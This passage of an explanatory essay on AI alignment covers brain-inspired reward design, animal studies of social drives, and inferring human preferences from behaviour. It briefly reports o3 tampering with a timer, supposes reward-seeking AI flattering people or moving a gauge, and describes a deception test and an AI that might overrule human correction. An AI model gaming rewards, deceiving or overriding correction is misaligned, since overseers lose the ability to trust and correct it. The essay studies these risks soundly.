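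Marblestone points out in Asterisk that a reward for survival or reproduction would come too late to teach a young animal anything. Evolution instead produced rewards for intermediate steps, such as warmth, play and exploration. These rewards differ between species. Beavers might find it rewarding to pick up sticks, while human infants pay special attention to faces and voices. An engineer training an AI system to restore a river faces a similar problem, because the river may take years to recover and the system needs feedback much sooner.

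### Innate circuits and learned ideas

Marblestone imagines making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. He would feel ashamed, and he thinks much of that feeling would come from a negative signal in his steering subsystem. But his innate circuits have no representation of a scientist or of admiration, because he learned those ideas during life. The same difficulty led Turner to deny that genes can directly reward thoughts about helping a friend. Byrnes calls it a symbol grounding problem, a term from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad.

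Byrnes's proposed solution is a set of learned predictors called Thought Assessors. Each one receives signals from many neurons in the learning subsystem and learns to predict one signal in the steering subsystem, such as the one for goosebumps, crying or running away. When the prediction is wrong, its connections change. Byrnes expects a human brain to have hundreds or thousands of these predictors, mostly in the striatum and nearby areas.

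He doesn't commit himself to a formula, but the simplest rule of this kind resembles Rescorla and Wagner's. Let $x_i$ be 1 when idea $i$ is active and 0 otherwise, $w_i$ the strength of its connection to the predictor, and $s$ the signal that the steering subsystem actually produces. The prediction $p$ and the change in each connection are

$$p = \sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad \Delta w_i = \alpha\,(s - p)\,x_i$$

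Suppose a baby's grandfather plays peekaboo with her, which makes her laugh for innate reasons, and let $\alpha = 0.5$:

| What happens | Prediction | Laughter signal | "Grandad" afterwards | "Kitchen" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peekaboo with Grandad in the kitchen | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Peekaboo with Grandad in the garden | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| An ordinary afternoon in the kitchen | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

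The predictor gradually learns to respond to Grandad and ignore the kitchen. Genes can't specify where in the brain the idea of Grandad will form, but they can connect the predictor's output to the laughter circuit before the baby has learned anything. The prediction alone can also trigger laughter, so the baby may eventually laugh at the sound of his footsteps.

### Why people laugh

Laughter is Byrnes's best-developed example. In *A Theory of Laughter*, he adopts the popular view that laughter evolved as a signal of play. Young squirrels get practice for real fights by chasing and wrestling, but a play fight can turn into a real one and endanger both animals. Dogs reduce this risk with a bow, rats with an ultrasonic chirp and people with a laugh.

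He hypothesizes that an innate circuit triggers laughter when the steering subsystem has some evidence of danger and stronger evidence of safety. Tickling fits this well, because the most ticklish places, such as the front of the neck, tend to be easy to injure. A child who trusts the tickler laughs, but one who is really frightened screams. As children grow up, learned ideas begin to supply the same two signals. For example, an embarrassing remark can signal a little danger, while the company of friends can signal safety.

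This would explain why so much laughter has nothing to do with jokes. The psychologist Robert Provine had assistants record what people said just before somebody laughed, and they judged only 10–20% of the remarks to be remotely funny. Typical remarks were "I'll see you guys later!" and "Can I join you?"

The theory is rather flexible. Byrnes admits that when someone offers a counterexample, he is likely to reply that another innate signal interfered, or that "danger" was only a rough word for the real signal. But he originally thought the circuit also needed evidence that someone else was present, and he dropped this requirement partly because an autistic reader said it didn't match their experience.

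Some of the relevant biology is known. *Play and tickling responses map to the lateral columns of the rat periaqueductal gray* (Gloveli, Simonnet et al., 2023) reports experiments on a midbrain region in rats that chased an experimenter's hand and chirped when tickled. Blocking the region with a drug made the rats chirp and play less. Tickling a rat's belly changed the firing of 70 of the 85 neurons recorded there. One group of cells responded strongly to both tickling and play, and fired less in conditions that make rats anxious. Using light to silence the part of the region that contains these cells also disrupted play.

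Marblestone wrote that researchers have found the circuits that detect when an animal should laugh, but Byrnes says nobody has yet identified the cells that weigh danger against safety. He suggests looking for them by tracing the connections into the region that Gloveli and colleagues studied. So there is good evidence for where the brain produces laughter, but the rule that triggers it is still a guess.

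### Compassion and spite

Byrnes calls the study of laughter a warm-up, because an AI that could laugh might still kill everyone. To produce compassion, innate circuits have to respond to what another person is feeling.

*Symbol grounding & human social instincts* starts from the way people flinch at other people's injuries. Our brains have learned that being punched in the stomach is a reason to cringe. The idea of someone else being punched overlaps with the idea of being punched ourselves, so it should produce a weaker version of the same signal. Byrnes calls this a transient empathetic simulation, and it gives the steering subsystem a clue about another person's feelings.

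The steering subsystem must also distinguish that clue from the man's own feelings. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* suggests how. Innate detectors for faces, voices and the like would briefly turn his attention away from his own body, so that any feeling his thoughts produced at that moment would be about the other person. What happens next depends on whether he likes that person. A crude summary of the proposed circuit is

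$$\text{reward} = \text{liking} \times \text{the other person's feeling}$$

| | The other person is happy (+1) | The other person is suffering (−1) |
|---|---|---|
| He likes them (+1) | +1: shared pleasure | −1: compassion |
| He hates them (−1) | −1: resentment | +1: schadenfreude |

Byrnes thinks the same circuit also makes people want to be liked. It would respond most strongly at moments such as eye contact, when the other person is usually thinking about them, so they would find it especially rewarding when a friend was pleased with them.

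An engineer who copied this circuit exactly would get the bottom row as well as the top. She could fix the liking at +1 for everyone, but then her system would earn reward whenever people felt good, which it could easily achieve through flattery. She would do better to understand why people sometimes tell their friends unwelcome truths, which the formula doesn't explain.

Byrnes is very confident about the innate detectors and the learned predictors, and fairly confident about the role of attention. He calls the circuit for compassion and spite speculative and "oversimplified at best".

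### Evidence from mice, songbirds and flies

The claim that the hypothalamus contains social drives has the clearest support. In *A Hypothalamic Circuit Underlying the Dynamic Control of Social Homeostasis*, Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2023) kept female mice alone for up to five days, then reunited each with a former cage mate. The longer a mouse had been alone, the more time she spent with her cage mate, much as an animal eats more after a longer fast.

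The researchers found one group of cells in the hypothalamus that was active during isolation and another that was active during reunions. They used light to control each group:

- When they activated the isolation cells, mice that already had company sought more of it. The mice also avoided the place where this happened, so the signal was probably unpleasant.
- When they silenced the isolation cells, lonely mice were less eager to socialise.
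- When they activated the reunion cells, lonely mice also socialised less, but they preferred the place where it happened.

A later study had more mixed results. *Short-term social isolation acts on hypothalamic neurons to promote social behavior* found that some cells in the same part of the hypothalamus became active when isolated females met another mouse. Temporarily silencing these cells reduced sniffing, calling and mounting. Destroying them reduced only mounting, perhaps because other cells had taken over their role in sniffing and calling. Finding cells that affect a behaviour therefore doesn't fully explain it. These experiments are also about wanting company, which is different from wanting a companion to be well.

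Songbirds provide evidence that a brain can reward itself for matching something it has learned. A young male zebra finch memorises an adult's song and then practises until he can copy it, without being given food for good notes. In *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds* (2016), Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues played a brief sound over one syllable a little under half the times a bird sang it, so that he heard himself make a mistake. Of 125 neurons in a dopamine-producing area of 26 birds' brains, 17 responded to the errors. Their firing fell by an average of 75% after a distorted syllable and rose by 77% when the syllable was undistorted. They did not react when the researchers played the same recordings to a silent bird, so the sound itself was not unpleasant.

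The signal also depends on what the bird is trying to do. *Dopaminergic error signals retune to social feedback during courtship* (Roeser, Gadagkar and colleagues, 2023) measured the gap between dopamine responses to clean and spoiled syllables. The gap averaged 7.4 on a standardised scale when males sang alone and 3.4 when they sang to a female. Her calls during the song triggered dopamine release instead.

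Marblestone attributes the finch's ability to judge his own singing to something like a Thought Assessor. That is possible, but Gadagkar and colleagues said it was unknown how the brain calculates the error. *Correctness is its own reward*, a later paper, describes the same puzzle of how a learner constructs its own reward when it has no external one. The finch's target, a memory of one song, is also much simpler than the idea of a friend.

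If Byrnes is right, a brain should have many separate teaching signals, and a fruit fly's brain does. According to *The neuronal architecture of the mushroom body provides a logic for associative learning*, the part of a fly's brain that learns about smells has 15 compartments and 20 types of dopamine neuron, and each type sends signals to only one or two compartments. *Input Connectivity Reveals Additional Heterogeneity of Dopaminergic Reinforcement in Drosophila* divides the dopamine neurons in one compartment into five subtypes. At least some of these have different functions, such as strengthening a memory of sugar or revising an old memory. This is good evidence that a brain can have many teaching signals, but a fly's might not be organised like a person's.

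Nobody has traced the whole proposed sequence in any mammal, from a learned social idea through a predictor to an innate signal and back to a change in what the animal wants. Marblestone thinks a proper test would require large brain-mapping projects and new research groups, and probably take more than a few years.

### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, one of the inventors of temporal-difference learning, argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that simple, general methods with huge amounts of computing power eventually beat methods built on researchers' ideas about how minds work. In chess, for example, massive search beat programs built around human understanding of the game. His argument gives AI researchers a reason to ignore the brain's innate rewards. Language models seem to fit the pattern he described. Their usual design, the transformer, owes little to the brain, and it became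 far more capable as developers gave it more data and computing power.

Marblestone accepts most of this, but he replies that training signals, unlike network designs and learning rules, remain largely unexplored. He hopes they will provide a "sweet lesson" from neuroscience.

This reply is good but limited, because Sutton's lesson is about how to make systems capable. More computing power would make the engineer's system better at earning whatever she rewarded, including a low reading on a gauge that it had moved.

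But a follower of Sutton could say that developers should learn the training signal from data as well. They already do this when they train a separate model on many human judgements and use its scores as rewards. This general method improves with scale, whereas a list of innate drives copied from the hypothalamus looks like the kind of hand-crafted design that general methods keep outperforming. A learned reward is still a proxy, and a capable system may find ways to exploit it, but innate signals are also proxies, and some are crude enough to make a chick follow a glider.

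Marblestone is right that the brain's rewards deserve more study, but being "least explored" doesn't make them the most useful. A fair test would be to train similar agents, some with brain-inspired rewards and others with rewards learned from human judgements, then compare how they treat people in situations that neither kind of training covered.

### Will future AI resemble a brain?

The proposal depends on Byrnes's forecast that developers will end up with model-based reinforcement learners that keep learning for as long as they run, as people do.

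He thinks developers will need this design because language models will not be enough. In early 2026, he wrote that no language model could come close to founding a company and building it up over several years to a billion dollars in annual revenue without any human help, even though the models could answer extremely hard exam questions. He attributes this limit to imitation, since language models get most of their ability from predicting what people write. He thinks imitation also explains why they usually interpret instructions sensibly. An AI that could work out things far beyond what people have written would not have this limit, but it would also lose this protection against misinterpreting instructions.

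Many AI researchers disagree. According to Marblestone, they think a large enough language model might know so much that it wouldn't need to keep learning, and might make good predictions without a separate model of the world. The company example depends on what models could do in early 2026, so anyone relying on it would need to recheck it against each new generation.

The two sides may also disagree less than they seem to, because developers already train language models with reinforcement learning. When o3 tampered with METR's timer, it behaved much as Byrnes would expect of a system with a badly chosen reward. Work on better rewards could therefore be useful even if no other kind of AI is needed.

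Thought Assessors would matter less in that case. Evolution had to connect innate circuits to ideas that did not exist yet and that genes could not identify. A language model already has a concept of friendship before reinforcement learning begins, and developers can use a second model that also recognises the concept to judge whether the first has behaved like a friend, although the second model might be fooled.

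### Kindness and unequal power

If the forecast is right and someone copies the brain's social rewards, the resulting AI might be far more powerful than anyone it deals with, a position people are rarely in.

People mostly live among others who can hit back, complain or leave. Some of what looks like kindness may therefore be prudence, and sceptics doubt that kindness would survive in a mind that nobody could punish. They cite the saying that power corrupts, but the way people treat farm animals is better evidence. Farmers have almost complete power over pigs and chickens, and most of their customers are content for them to use it to produce cheap meat.

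Concern for others doesn't require equal power, as people who care for animals show. A woman who sits up all night with a sick donkey at a sanctuary gets nothing from the donkey in return, and it could not punish her for going to bed. Some rulers with very few checks on them have also been fairly benevolent.

These cases show that a human brain can produce concern for the powerless, which a purely theoretical argument could not establish, but they don't show that it usually does. The same country can have donkey sanctuaries and battery farms, and the same person can love her dog and eat bacon. Such inconsistency is to be expected if Byrnes's formula is roughly correct, because compassion then depends on whom a person likes and whose feelings she thinks about. An engineer who wanted to rely on human kindness would need to know how the woman at the sanctuary differs from her neighbours, and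 whether any of those differences could be built into a reward function.

A separate worry is that greater intelligence might make an AI less kind. Clever people don't seem to be noticeably less kind than others, and some studies have found them slightly kinder. But the gap in intelligence between the cleverest person and an average one may be tiny compared with the gap between people and a future AI.

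A much more capable mind would also think in different terms, and its learned predictors might not adapt. Suppose a predictor has learned to respond to an AI's idea of a person, and the AI then develops a better theory in which people are complicated patterns of cells and habits. The predictor might stop responding, much as the diamond-making program's goal might refer to nothing in its new physics. In Byrnes's account of how young geese learn whom to follow, the predictor for "mother" learns only between 13 and 16 hours after hatching and then stays fixed. That protects it from later mistakes, but it would work poorly for an AI whose ideas kept changing. A predictor that kept learning could adapt to the new ideas, but it could also drift towards something nobody intended.

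Without waiting for neuroscience, researchers could start to test whether agents stay helpful as they become more powerful than those they help. They could train simulated agents to help one another, then gradually give some of them far more computing power and see whether they keep helping the others. Good behaviour in a simple simulation would be weak evidence that a superintelligence would behave well, but a failure would be a useful warning.

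### Maternal instinct

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has suggested the maternal instinct in mammals as a model for AI motivation. Marblestone reports that Hinton has become more optimistic about alignment because this instinct gives a baby a great deal of control over a much more intelligent and powerful mother. Marblestone calls the idea "wacky-sounding" but thinks Byrnes's framework could turn it into a research programme. Neuroscientists have already found groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control parenting, and they could compare these circuits in related species with different social instincts.

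A mother's care for her baby is a better model for AI motivation than friendship, because it involves a difference in power. But the baby controls only some of what its mother does. It can get her out of bed at night, for example, but can't persuade her to return something dangerous she has taken away. An AI with a similar attitude might look after people very well while overruling them whenever it thought it knew better, and alignment is supposed to leave people able to correct the AI.

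The parental instinct is also selective. Most parents do far more for their own children than for a stranger's, and an AI might regard copies of itself as its children. The instinct can also fail completely, as in the infanticide in earlier societies that Sotala mentions. An engineer would have to copy the devotion but change who receives it, which would require understanding how the brain determines which children a parent cares for.

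### Self-other overlap

Engineers can try some ideas from the psychology of empathy without knowing how the brain implements them. One such idea is that people treat others better when their brains represent self and others in similar ways. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) tested a version of this on language models in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*. They gave a model pairs of similar sentences, one about itself and one about somebody else, and trained it to respond to both with more similar internal activity.

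In the main test, a would-be thief wants to take one of the model's possessions. The model can protect a valuable object by directing him to the room with the cheap one. The researchers counted how often it did so:

| Model | Deceptive answers before | Deceptive answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion weights | 73.6% | 17.2% |
| Gemma, 27 billion weights | 100% | 9.3% |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion weights | 100% | 2.7% |

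The smallest model did about as well as before on general tasks, and the others did slightly worse.

These effects are large for such simple training, but they are hard to interpret. The trained model might have become more honest, or it might have partly confused the thief with itself and named the room where it would want to go. A helpful system has to distinguish itself from others. For example, it must consider a user's peanut allergy without assuming that everyone has one. The test is also an odd measure of good character, since many decent people would lie to a thief.

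Byrnes's account of empathy suggests that overlap could help an AI notice that someone was suffering without giving it any reason to care. He thinks the overlap between "my stomach" and "his stomach" provides information about another person's feelings, which the brain uses for envy and schadenfreude as well as for compassion. Reducing deception in one kind of scenario is still worthwhile, but researchers should next test the trained models where honesty and kindness conflict, and where an accurate answer requires knowing that the other person wants something different.

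### Could this research speed up AI?

Even if the brain has useful lessons for alignment, developers might apply the ones about intelligence first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised a similar concern in *Superintelligence* (2014) when discussing whether to promote whole brain emulation. He warned that researchers trying to copy a brain might learn enough to build neuromorphic AI before they had a faithful copy. Such an AI would borrow some of the brain's methods without reproducing a human mind, and Bostrom thought it might be less safe than either an emulation or an AI designed from first principles.

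His argument can make brain research a bad bet even for someone who thinks emulations are the safest option. Suppose the chance of disaster is 10% with an emulation, 30% with an AI designed from first principles and 50% with neuromorphic AI. If nobody studies brains, the AI from first principles comes first and the risk is 30%. If a big research effort gives emulation a 20% chance of coming first, neuromorphic AI 60% and the other kind 20%, the risk is

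$$0.2 \times 10\% + 0.6 \times 50\% + 0.2 \times 30\% = 38\%$$

The numbers are invented, and different ones could reverse the conclusion. In particular, if developers are going to build brain-like AI anyway, as Byrnes expects, avoiding brain research won't prevent it, so researchers may as well study which rewards would make it kind.

Byrnes wants researchers to study the brain's reward function and, for now, leave its learning algorithm alone. The two are largely separate questions. A scientist can use cheese and electric shocks to study how rats learn without knowing what else a rat's brain rewards. Byrnes has the impression that neuroscientists have written thousands of papers about how the brain learns from rewards and almost none directly about what the whole set of rewards is. He thinks that identifying the rewards matters much more for safety, and that the social rewards matter most.

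This is a sensible way to choose projects, although the division is not exact. Some innate rewards make a learner more capable. Curiosity and play lead an animal to practise useful skills, and an infant's interest in voices helps it learn to talk, so a developer with no interest in safety might want to know how these rewards work. Thought Assessors are also hard to classify, because they belong to the learning subsystem but Byrnes thinks they are how compassion becomes attached to ideas. The circuits specific to compassion are safer to study, because a developer who only wants a more capable system has little use for them. For the same reason, someone who cares about safety will probably have to pay for the research.

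## Inferring what people want from what they do

Anglers, swimmers and barge operators want different things from the engineer's river, and she couldn't learn what they want from a theorem about all agents or a map of the hypothalamus. Even Kosoy, who wants a theory general enough for aliens, wants it to cover people so that AI systems can learn values from them. Learning what people want is the part of alignment where knowledge of one particular optimiser, the human, may be indispensable.

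The engineer could ask people what they want, but they may not know or may find it hard to explain. She could also watch what they do. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for behaviour that earns a lot of reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out that some uses of the method don't require the right reward function. Someone who only wants a machine to copy a skilled driver can tolerate a wrong account of the driver's motives if the copy drives well, but someone who wants the machine to serve the driver needs the account to be right.

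### Noisy rationality

To work backwards from behaviour, a program needs an assumption about how people turn wants into actions. If it assumed that people never make mistakes, a single mistake could rule out the true explanation. Most researchers therefore assume noisy rationality, which means that people usually choose what is best for them and make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give the standard formula for the probability that a person in situation $s$ takes action $a$:

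$$P(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward the person can expect after taking the action, and $\beta$ measures how rational the person is. If $\beta$ is 0, the person chooses at random, and if it is very large, they almost always pick the best action.

Suppose a swimmer called Maya can use a murky pool near her house or a clear one a mile upstream. If she cares most about clean water, the clear pool is worth 2 to her and the murky one 1. If she cares most about convenience, the values are the other way round. With $\beta = 1$, someone who prefers clean water picks the clear pool with probability

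$$\frac{e^{2}}{e^{2} + e^{1}} \approx 0.73$$

and someone who prefers convenience picks it with probability 0.27. A program that began with no opinion would be 73% sure after one walk upstream that Maya prefers clean water, and 95% sure after three.

Suppose Maya resolves every evening to walk upstream, but every morning she can't face the walk and uses the murky pool. The formula treats each slip as an independent accident, so after ten such mornings the program would assign a 99.995% probability to her preferring convenience. It might then advise the engineer not to clean the water.

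### Opposite goals, identical behaviour

Some uncertainty about a person's reward function is harmless. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change which action is best. The program can reduce other uncertainty by watching Maya in new circumstances, such as a day when a friend offers her a lift. But *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a kind of uncertainty that no amount of watching can remove.

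They divide the explanation of a person's behaviour into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$. The planner stands for everything that turns wants into actions, including biases and mistakes. An explanation fits if $p(R)$ equals the person's behaviour. They also make the generous assumption that the AI already knows what the person would do in every situation. Even then, very different explanations fit. Take an angler who catches plenty of trout:

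- He wants trout and is good at catching them.
- He wants to avoid trout, but he plans so badly that he always does the opposite of what he should.
- He wants nothing, and his actions have no connection with wants.
- He wants to make exactly the movements he makes, each for its own sake.

The explanation in which he wants to avoid trout comes from reversing both parts of the sensible one. If $-p$ is a planner that treats every reward function as $p$ would treat its negative, then

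$$(-p)(-R) = p(R)$$

Filan's badly written maze program finds the shortest path, although its labels suggest it is looking for the longest. It could be described as a competent program with the objective of finding short paths, or a hopeless one with the objective of finding long paths. On AXRP, Hubinger chose the first description, because the program's real objective should be the negative of the one its labels suggest. Filan was less sure that this settled the general question, since the optimisers he writes often fail to find the best answer. No program could fail at its objective if the objective were always whatever the program achieved.

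Scientists usually choose between explanations that fit the same data by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and argue that this preference doesn't help here. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to generate the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. The explanation that the angler wants nothing is close to this minimum, because it needs only that description and a few more instructions. The sensible explanation is probably longer, because it must also record how large each of his biases is in each situation. They argue informally that it is longer, and call this a conjecture.

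Reversing both the goal and the planner adds only a few instructions to the program. AIXI's weighting favours shorter programs so strongly that even a few instructions could matter. But which version is shorter may depend on the programming language, so the difference in length is a poor reason to conclude that someone wants one thing rather than its opposite.

In physics, this would cause little trouble. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post, observes that two theories that always make the same predictions are equally useful for making them. But an AI that serves the angler also has to decide what to do for him, and it would stock the river with trout under one explanation and remove them under the other. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the AI needs assumptions that observation alone can't justify, about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly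 rational. They call these normative assumptions.

People evidently have such assumptions, because they often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being foolish. If Maya groans as she gets into the murky pool, most people would guess that she would rather be upstream, because they assume that groans express displeasure. An AI that didn't share this assumption could watch her groan for years without learning that she was unhappy.

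### What psychology can supply

One way to supply the assumptions is to build known biases into the planner. According to Skalse and Abate, a large body of research suggests that people discount the future hyperbolically. In the usual formula, a reward of size $A$ after a delay $D$ has the value

$$V = \frac{A}{1 + kD}$$

where $k$ measures impatience. Suppose the comfort of the nearby pool is worth 5 to Maya immediately, the clear pool is worth 8 an hour later, and $k = 1$ per hour. In the morning the nearby pool wins by 5 to 4. Ten hours earlier, its value was $5/11 \approx 0.45$ and that of the clear pool was $8/12 \approx 0.67$, so she resolved to walk upstream. Standard methods assume that each hour of delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion, in which case she would never change her mind like this. Evans and colleagues developed a method of inference for people who discount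 roughly hyperbolically, and a program that used it could work out from Maya's resolutions and her lapses that she does value clean water.

The formula describes both the evening Maya and the morning Maya, but it doesn't determine which of them the engineer should listen to. Most people would side with the evening Maya, at least about swimming. Siding with her is another normative assumption, though a much more modest one than the AI would need without any psychology.

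Many apparent mistakes may come from limited time and brainpower. In *Humans*, Griffiths (2019) imagines a superintelligence trying to work out what the people around it want. It shouldn't conclude that they don't want to cure cancer just because they haven't done it. He recommends modelling people as resource-rational, meaning that they decide in whatever way gives the best results after accounting for the time and effort of thinking. He explains why people overestimate shark attacks in this way.

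Suppose an angler can inspect as many fishing spots as he likes, each equally likely to have any quality from 0 to 10. The best of $n$ spots has an average quality of $10n/(n+1)$. If each inspection costs him 0.6, his average gain is

$$\frac{10n}{n+1} - 0.6n$$

which is 5.5 for two spots, 5.7 for three and 5.6 for four. He should stop after three, even though a better spot may be just round the bend. A program that assumed he had compared every spot on the river would have to invent a reason for his choice, perhaps a fondness for overhanging willows.

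*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) analyses what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person was choosing between. If a shopper can't judge a cheaper product on its merits and the robot doesn't account for this, it will wrongly infer that she values flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the person's choice is the worst of the options the robot considers, judged by their true reward function, and the robot updates strongly towards the opposite reward function.

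After Griffiths's talk, the political scientist Robert Axelrod objected that people eat too much sugar and fat even when they know it is bad for them, which limited calculation hardly explains. Griffiths replied that he didn't claim to explain every kind of poor choice. Armstrong and Mindermann have a deeper objection. They say that treating biases as efficient requires assuming that human goals are roughly those of evolution, which they think is clearly false. This seems too strong, since the angler's calculation works for any goal he has. But the calculation can't show that he is sensible, because it assumes that he is.

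Psychologists can also study how people infer one another's goals. A common account is inverse planning, in which an observer imagines the plan each possible goal would lead to and picks the goal whose plan best matches what the person did. Griffiths does something like this with his two small children, whose strange actions make sense only to someone who knows how toddlers think. An AI that made the same inferences as people would share many of their normative assumptions.

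An AI that copied people's judgements would also absorb their disagreements, so it would still have to decide whose judgements to copy. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another study, people disagreed about which answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

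### When the model of the person is wrong

No model of people will be perfect, so it matters how badly an imperfect one distorts inferences about what they want. Chan and colleagues tested this on simulated people, because nobody knows a real person's true reward function and so the inferences couldn't be checked. They gave the simulated people biases such as short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. When a program assumed noisy rationality instead of the real bias, its conclusions were sometimes worse than the estimate it had started with before seeing any behaviour. Assuming the right type of bias often improved the conclusions a lot, even when the assumed strength was wrong.

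They also found that irrational people can be easier to understand than rational ones. In a driving simulation, a program had to work out which of four preferences a driver had, so it started with $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ units of uncertainty. Watching a driver who planned three steps ahead removed 0.70 units, but watching one who planned seven steps ahead removed only 0.004. Far-sighted drivers all merged between the same two cars, whatever their preferences. Short-sighted drivers who cared a lot about speed went off the road to overtake, which revealed their preference.

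Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, have both bad and good news. They proved that a model can be almost exactly right about how people behave and still lead to a hopelessly wrong reward function. But their proof relies on a person whose oddities occur at precisely the actions the program observes, which is unlikely. Under a smoothness assumption, they also proved that

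$$\text{average error in the reward} \le \frac{2}{c} \times \text{error in the model of the person}$$

where $c$ is larger when the person's choices respond more sharply to changes in reward. Roughly, the assumption is that if Maya already prefers clear water, making it more valuable to her will never make her start preferring the murky pool. They found simple cases that break it, but many realistic biases don't.

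In another experiment, ten people played a game in which they had to land a spacecraft on a pad. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. A program that tried to infer the pad's location from their play got it wrong when it assumed they were nearly perfect pilots. Its estimate improved steadily as its model of the players became more accurate.

This is encouraging for psychologists because it suggests that each improvement in their models will help. But Hong and colleagues assume that there is exactly one reward function to find, so their result doesn't apply to Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. It was also obvious what the players wanted, so anyone could check an estimate of their goal against the position of the landing pad. We have no similar way to check an AI's estimate of how much Maya values clean water.

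### Models that predict human choices

Researchers can now predict people's choices without writing down a theory of their biases. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) further trained a version of Llama with 70 billion weights on more than 10 million choices, made by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of people it hadn't been trained on better than specialised psychological models did in all but one experiment. On average it gave the choice people made a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the specialised models. It also predicted choices well in unfamiliar experiments, including a version of the two-step task with magic carpets instead of spaceships.

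The critics have two main complaints about Centaur. One, raised by Xie and Zhu in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, is that it might rely on patterns in a person's earlier choices and largely ignore the task. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested this on smaller models with the same kind of training by replacing the details of what participants saw, and of the results of their choices, with generic wording. The models lost 76% of what they had learned and did worse than chance, so they must have been using those details.

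Oh and Gobet also found that a model with 600 million weights could match Centaur on familiar experiments. But on 18 new experiments, only three of their 14 trained models beat the best model without the extra training. Predictions are therefore much less trustworthy for choices unlike those in the familiar experiments, such as how a town would vote on a new weir.

The other complaint is that predicting behaviour doesn't explain it. Pirolli (2025) argues in *Not Even Wrong* that Centaur leads towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. Oh and Gobet agree that such models explain nothing about how people choose, but think they are useful for estimating how predictable the choices are.

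The second complaint is more serious for alignment. Armstrong and Mindermann already assumed that the AI could predict everything a person does. A perfect version of Centaur could make those predictions, but the AI would still have to decide whether the angler likes trout.

Ordinary chatbots are not especially good at predicting people either. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) compared models on almost 26 million responses from 208,000 people. Post-training, which turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant, consistently made models worse at predicting the responses. The effect was small, but in the Qwen family it grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even as the raw models kept improving. Telling a model a participant's age, nationality, education and similar details barely changed how well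 it predicted that person's responses. So the engineer shouldn't expect a model to use a description of one angler to work out what he wants.

An assistant can understand people without behaving like them, just as a doctor can understand a patient's fear of needles without sharing it. But developers who want to simulate people may do better with a raw model, or with training like Centaur's, which improved predictions even on experiments that were not in its training data.

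### Is there anything to infer?

All these methods assume that people have preferences before anyone tries to infer them, but sometimes they may not. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The order of survey questions can also change what people say about their values. If the price someone would pay for chocolate depends on which number they have just thought about, there may be no true price for an AI to discover.

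This is worse for AI than for psychology, because an AI that helps people will also influence them. If the engineer's system asks residents about flooding before it asks about fish, it may create the preference for high banks that it then reports. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest testing for manipulation by checking whether the AI pushes people into situations where they choose badly by the standard of their own reward function. But this test requires already knowing the reward function that the AI was trying to find.

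Some neuroscientists doubt that the brain contains anything like a reward function for choices. Many neurons become more active when an animal considers a more valuable option, as if the brain stored a value for each one. Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argue that this activity could reflect other things that accompany value, and that a brain could choose well without putting a single value on each option. For example, Maya might just have learned to turn left at her gate. If they are right, the plan in *Neuroscience and Alignment* to decode human values from the brain would be much harder to carry out, because there would be no list of values to read.

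A reward function could still usefully summarise what Maya does even if nothing in her brain corresponds to it, as behavioural definitions of a goal allow. It would work well for stable preferences, such as not wanting to catch a disease from the river, and badly for unstable ones, such as how much she would pay to avoid a slight smell. The engineer could reasonably start with the stable preferences, which probably include most of those that would be disastrous to get wrong.

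The strongest reason to doubt that alignment needs a psychological theory is that language models may learn enough about what people want without one. Their training data includes many accounts of people explaining their motives, regretting their choices and criticising other people's. These accounts contain the normative assumptions that a record of behaviour alone lacks. A current model could easily infer why Maya groans without being given a formula for hyperbolic discounting.

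Armstrong and Mindermann could reply that writing is behaviour too, and that interpreting it requires assuming people mostly mean what they write. That is true, but nearly everyone accepts this assumption, so for everyday wants their result is less of an obstacle than it appeared in 2017. Psychology remains useful where people's own accounts are unreliable, for example when they don't notice that a number or the order of the questions has influenced them. It could also help check whether a model's guesses about people are right.

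Hong and colleagues acknowledge that reward learning doesn't specify whose reward to learn or how to combine different people's values. If the barge operators want a deep channel and the anglers want the shallow gravel where trout spawn, the engineer can learn exactly how much each group cares and still not know where to dredge.
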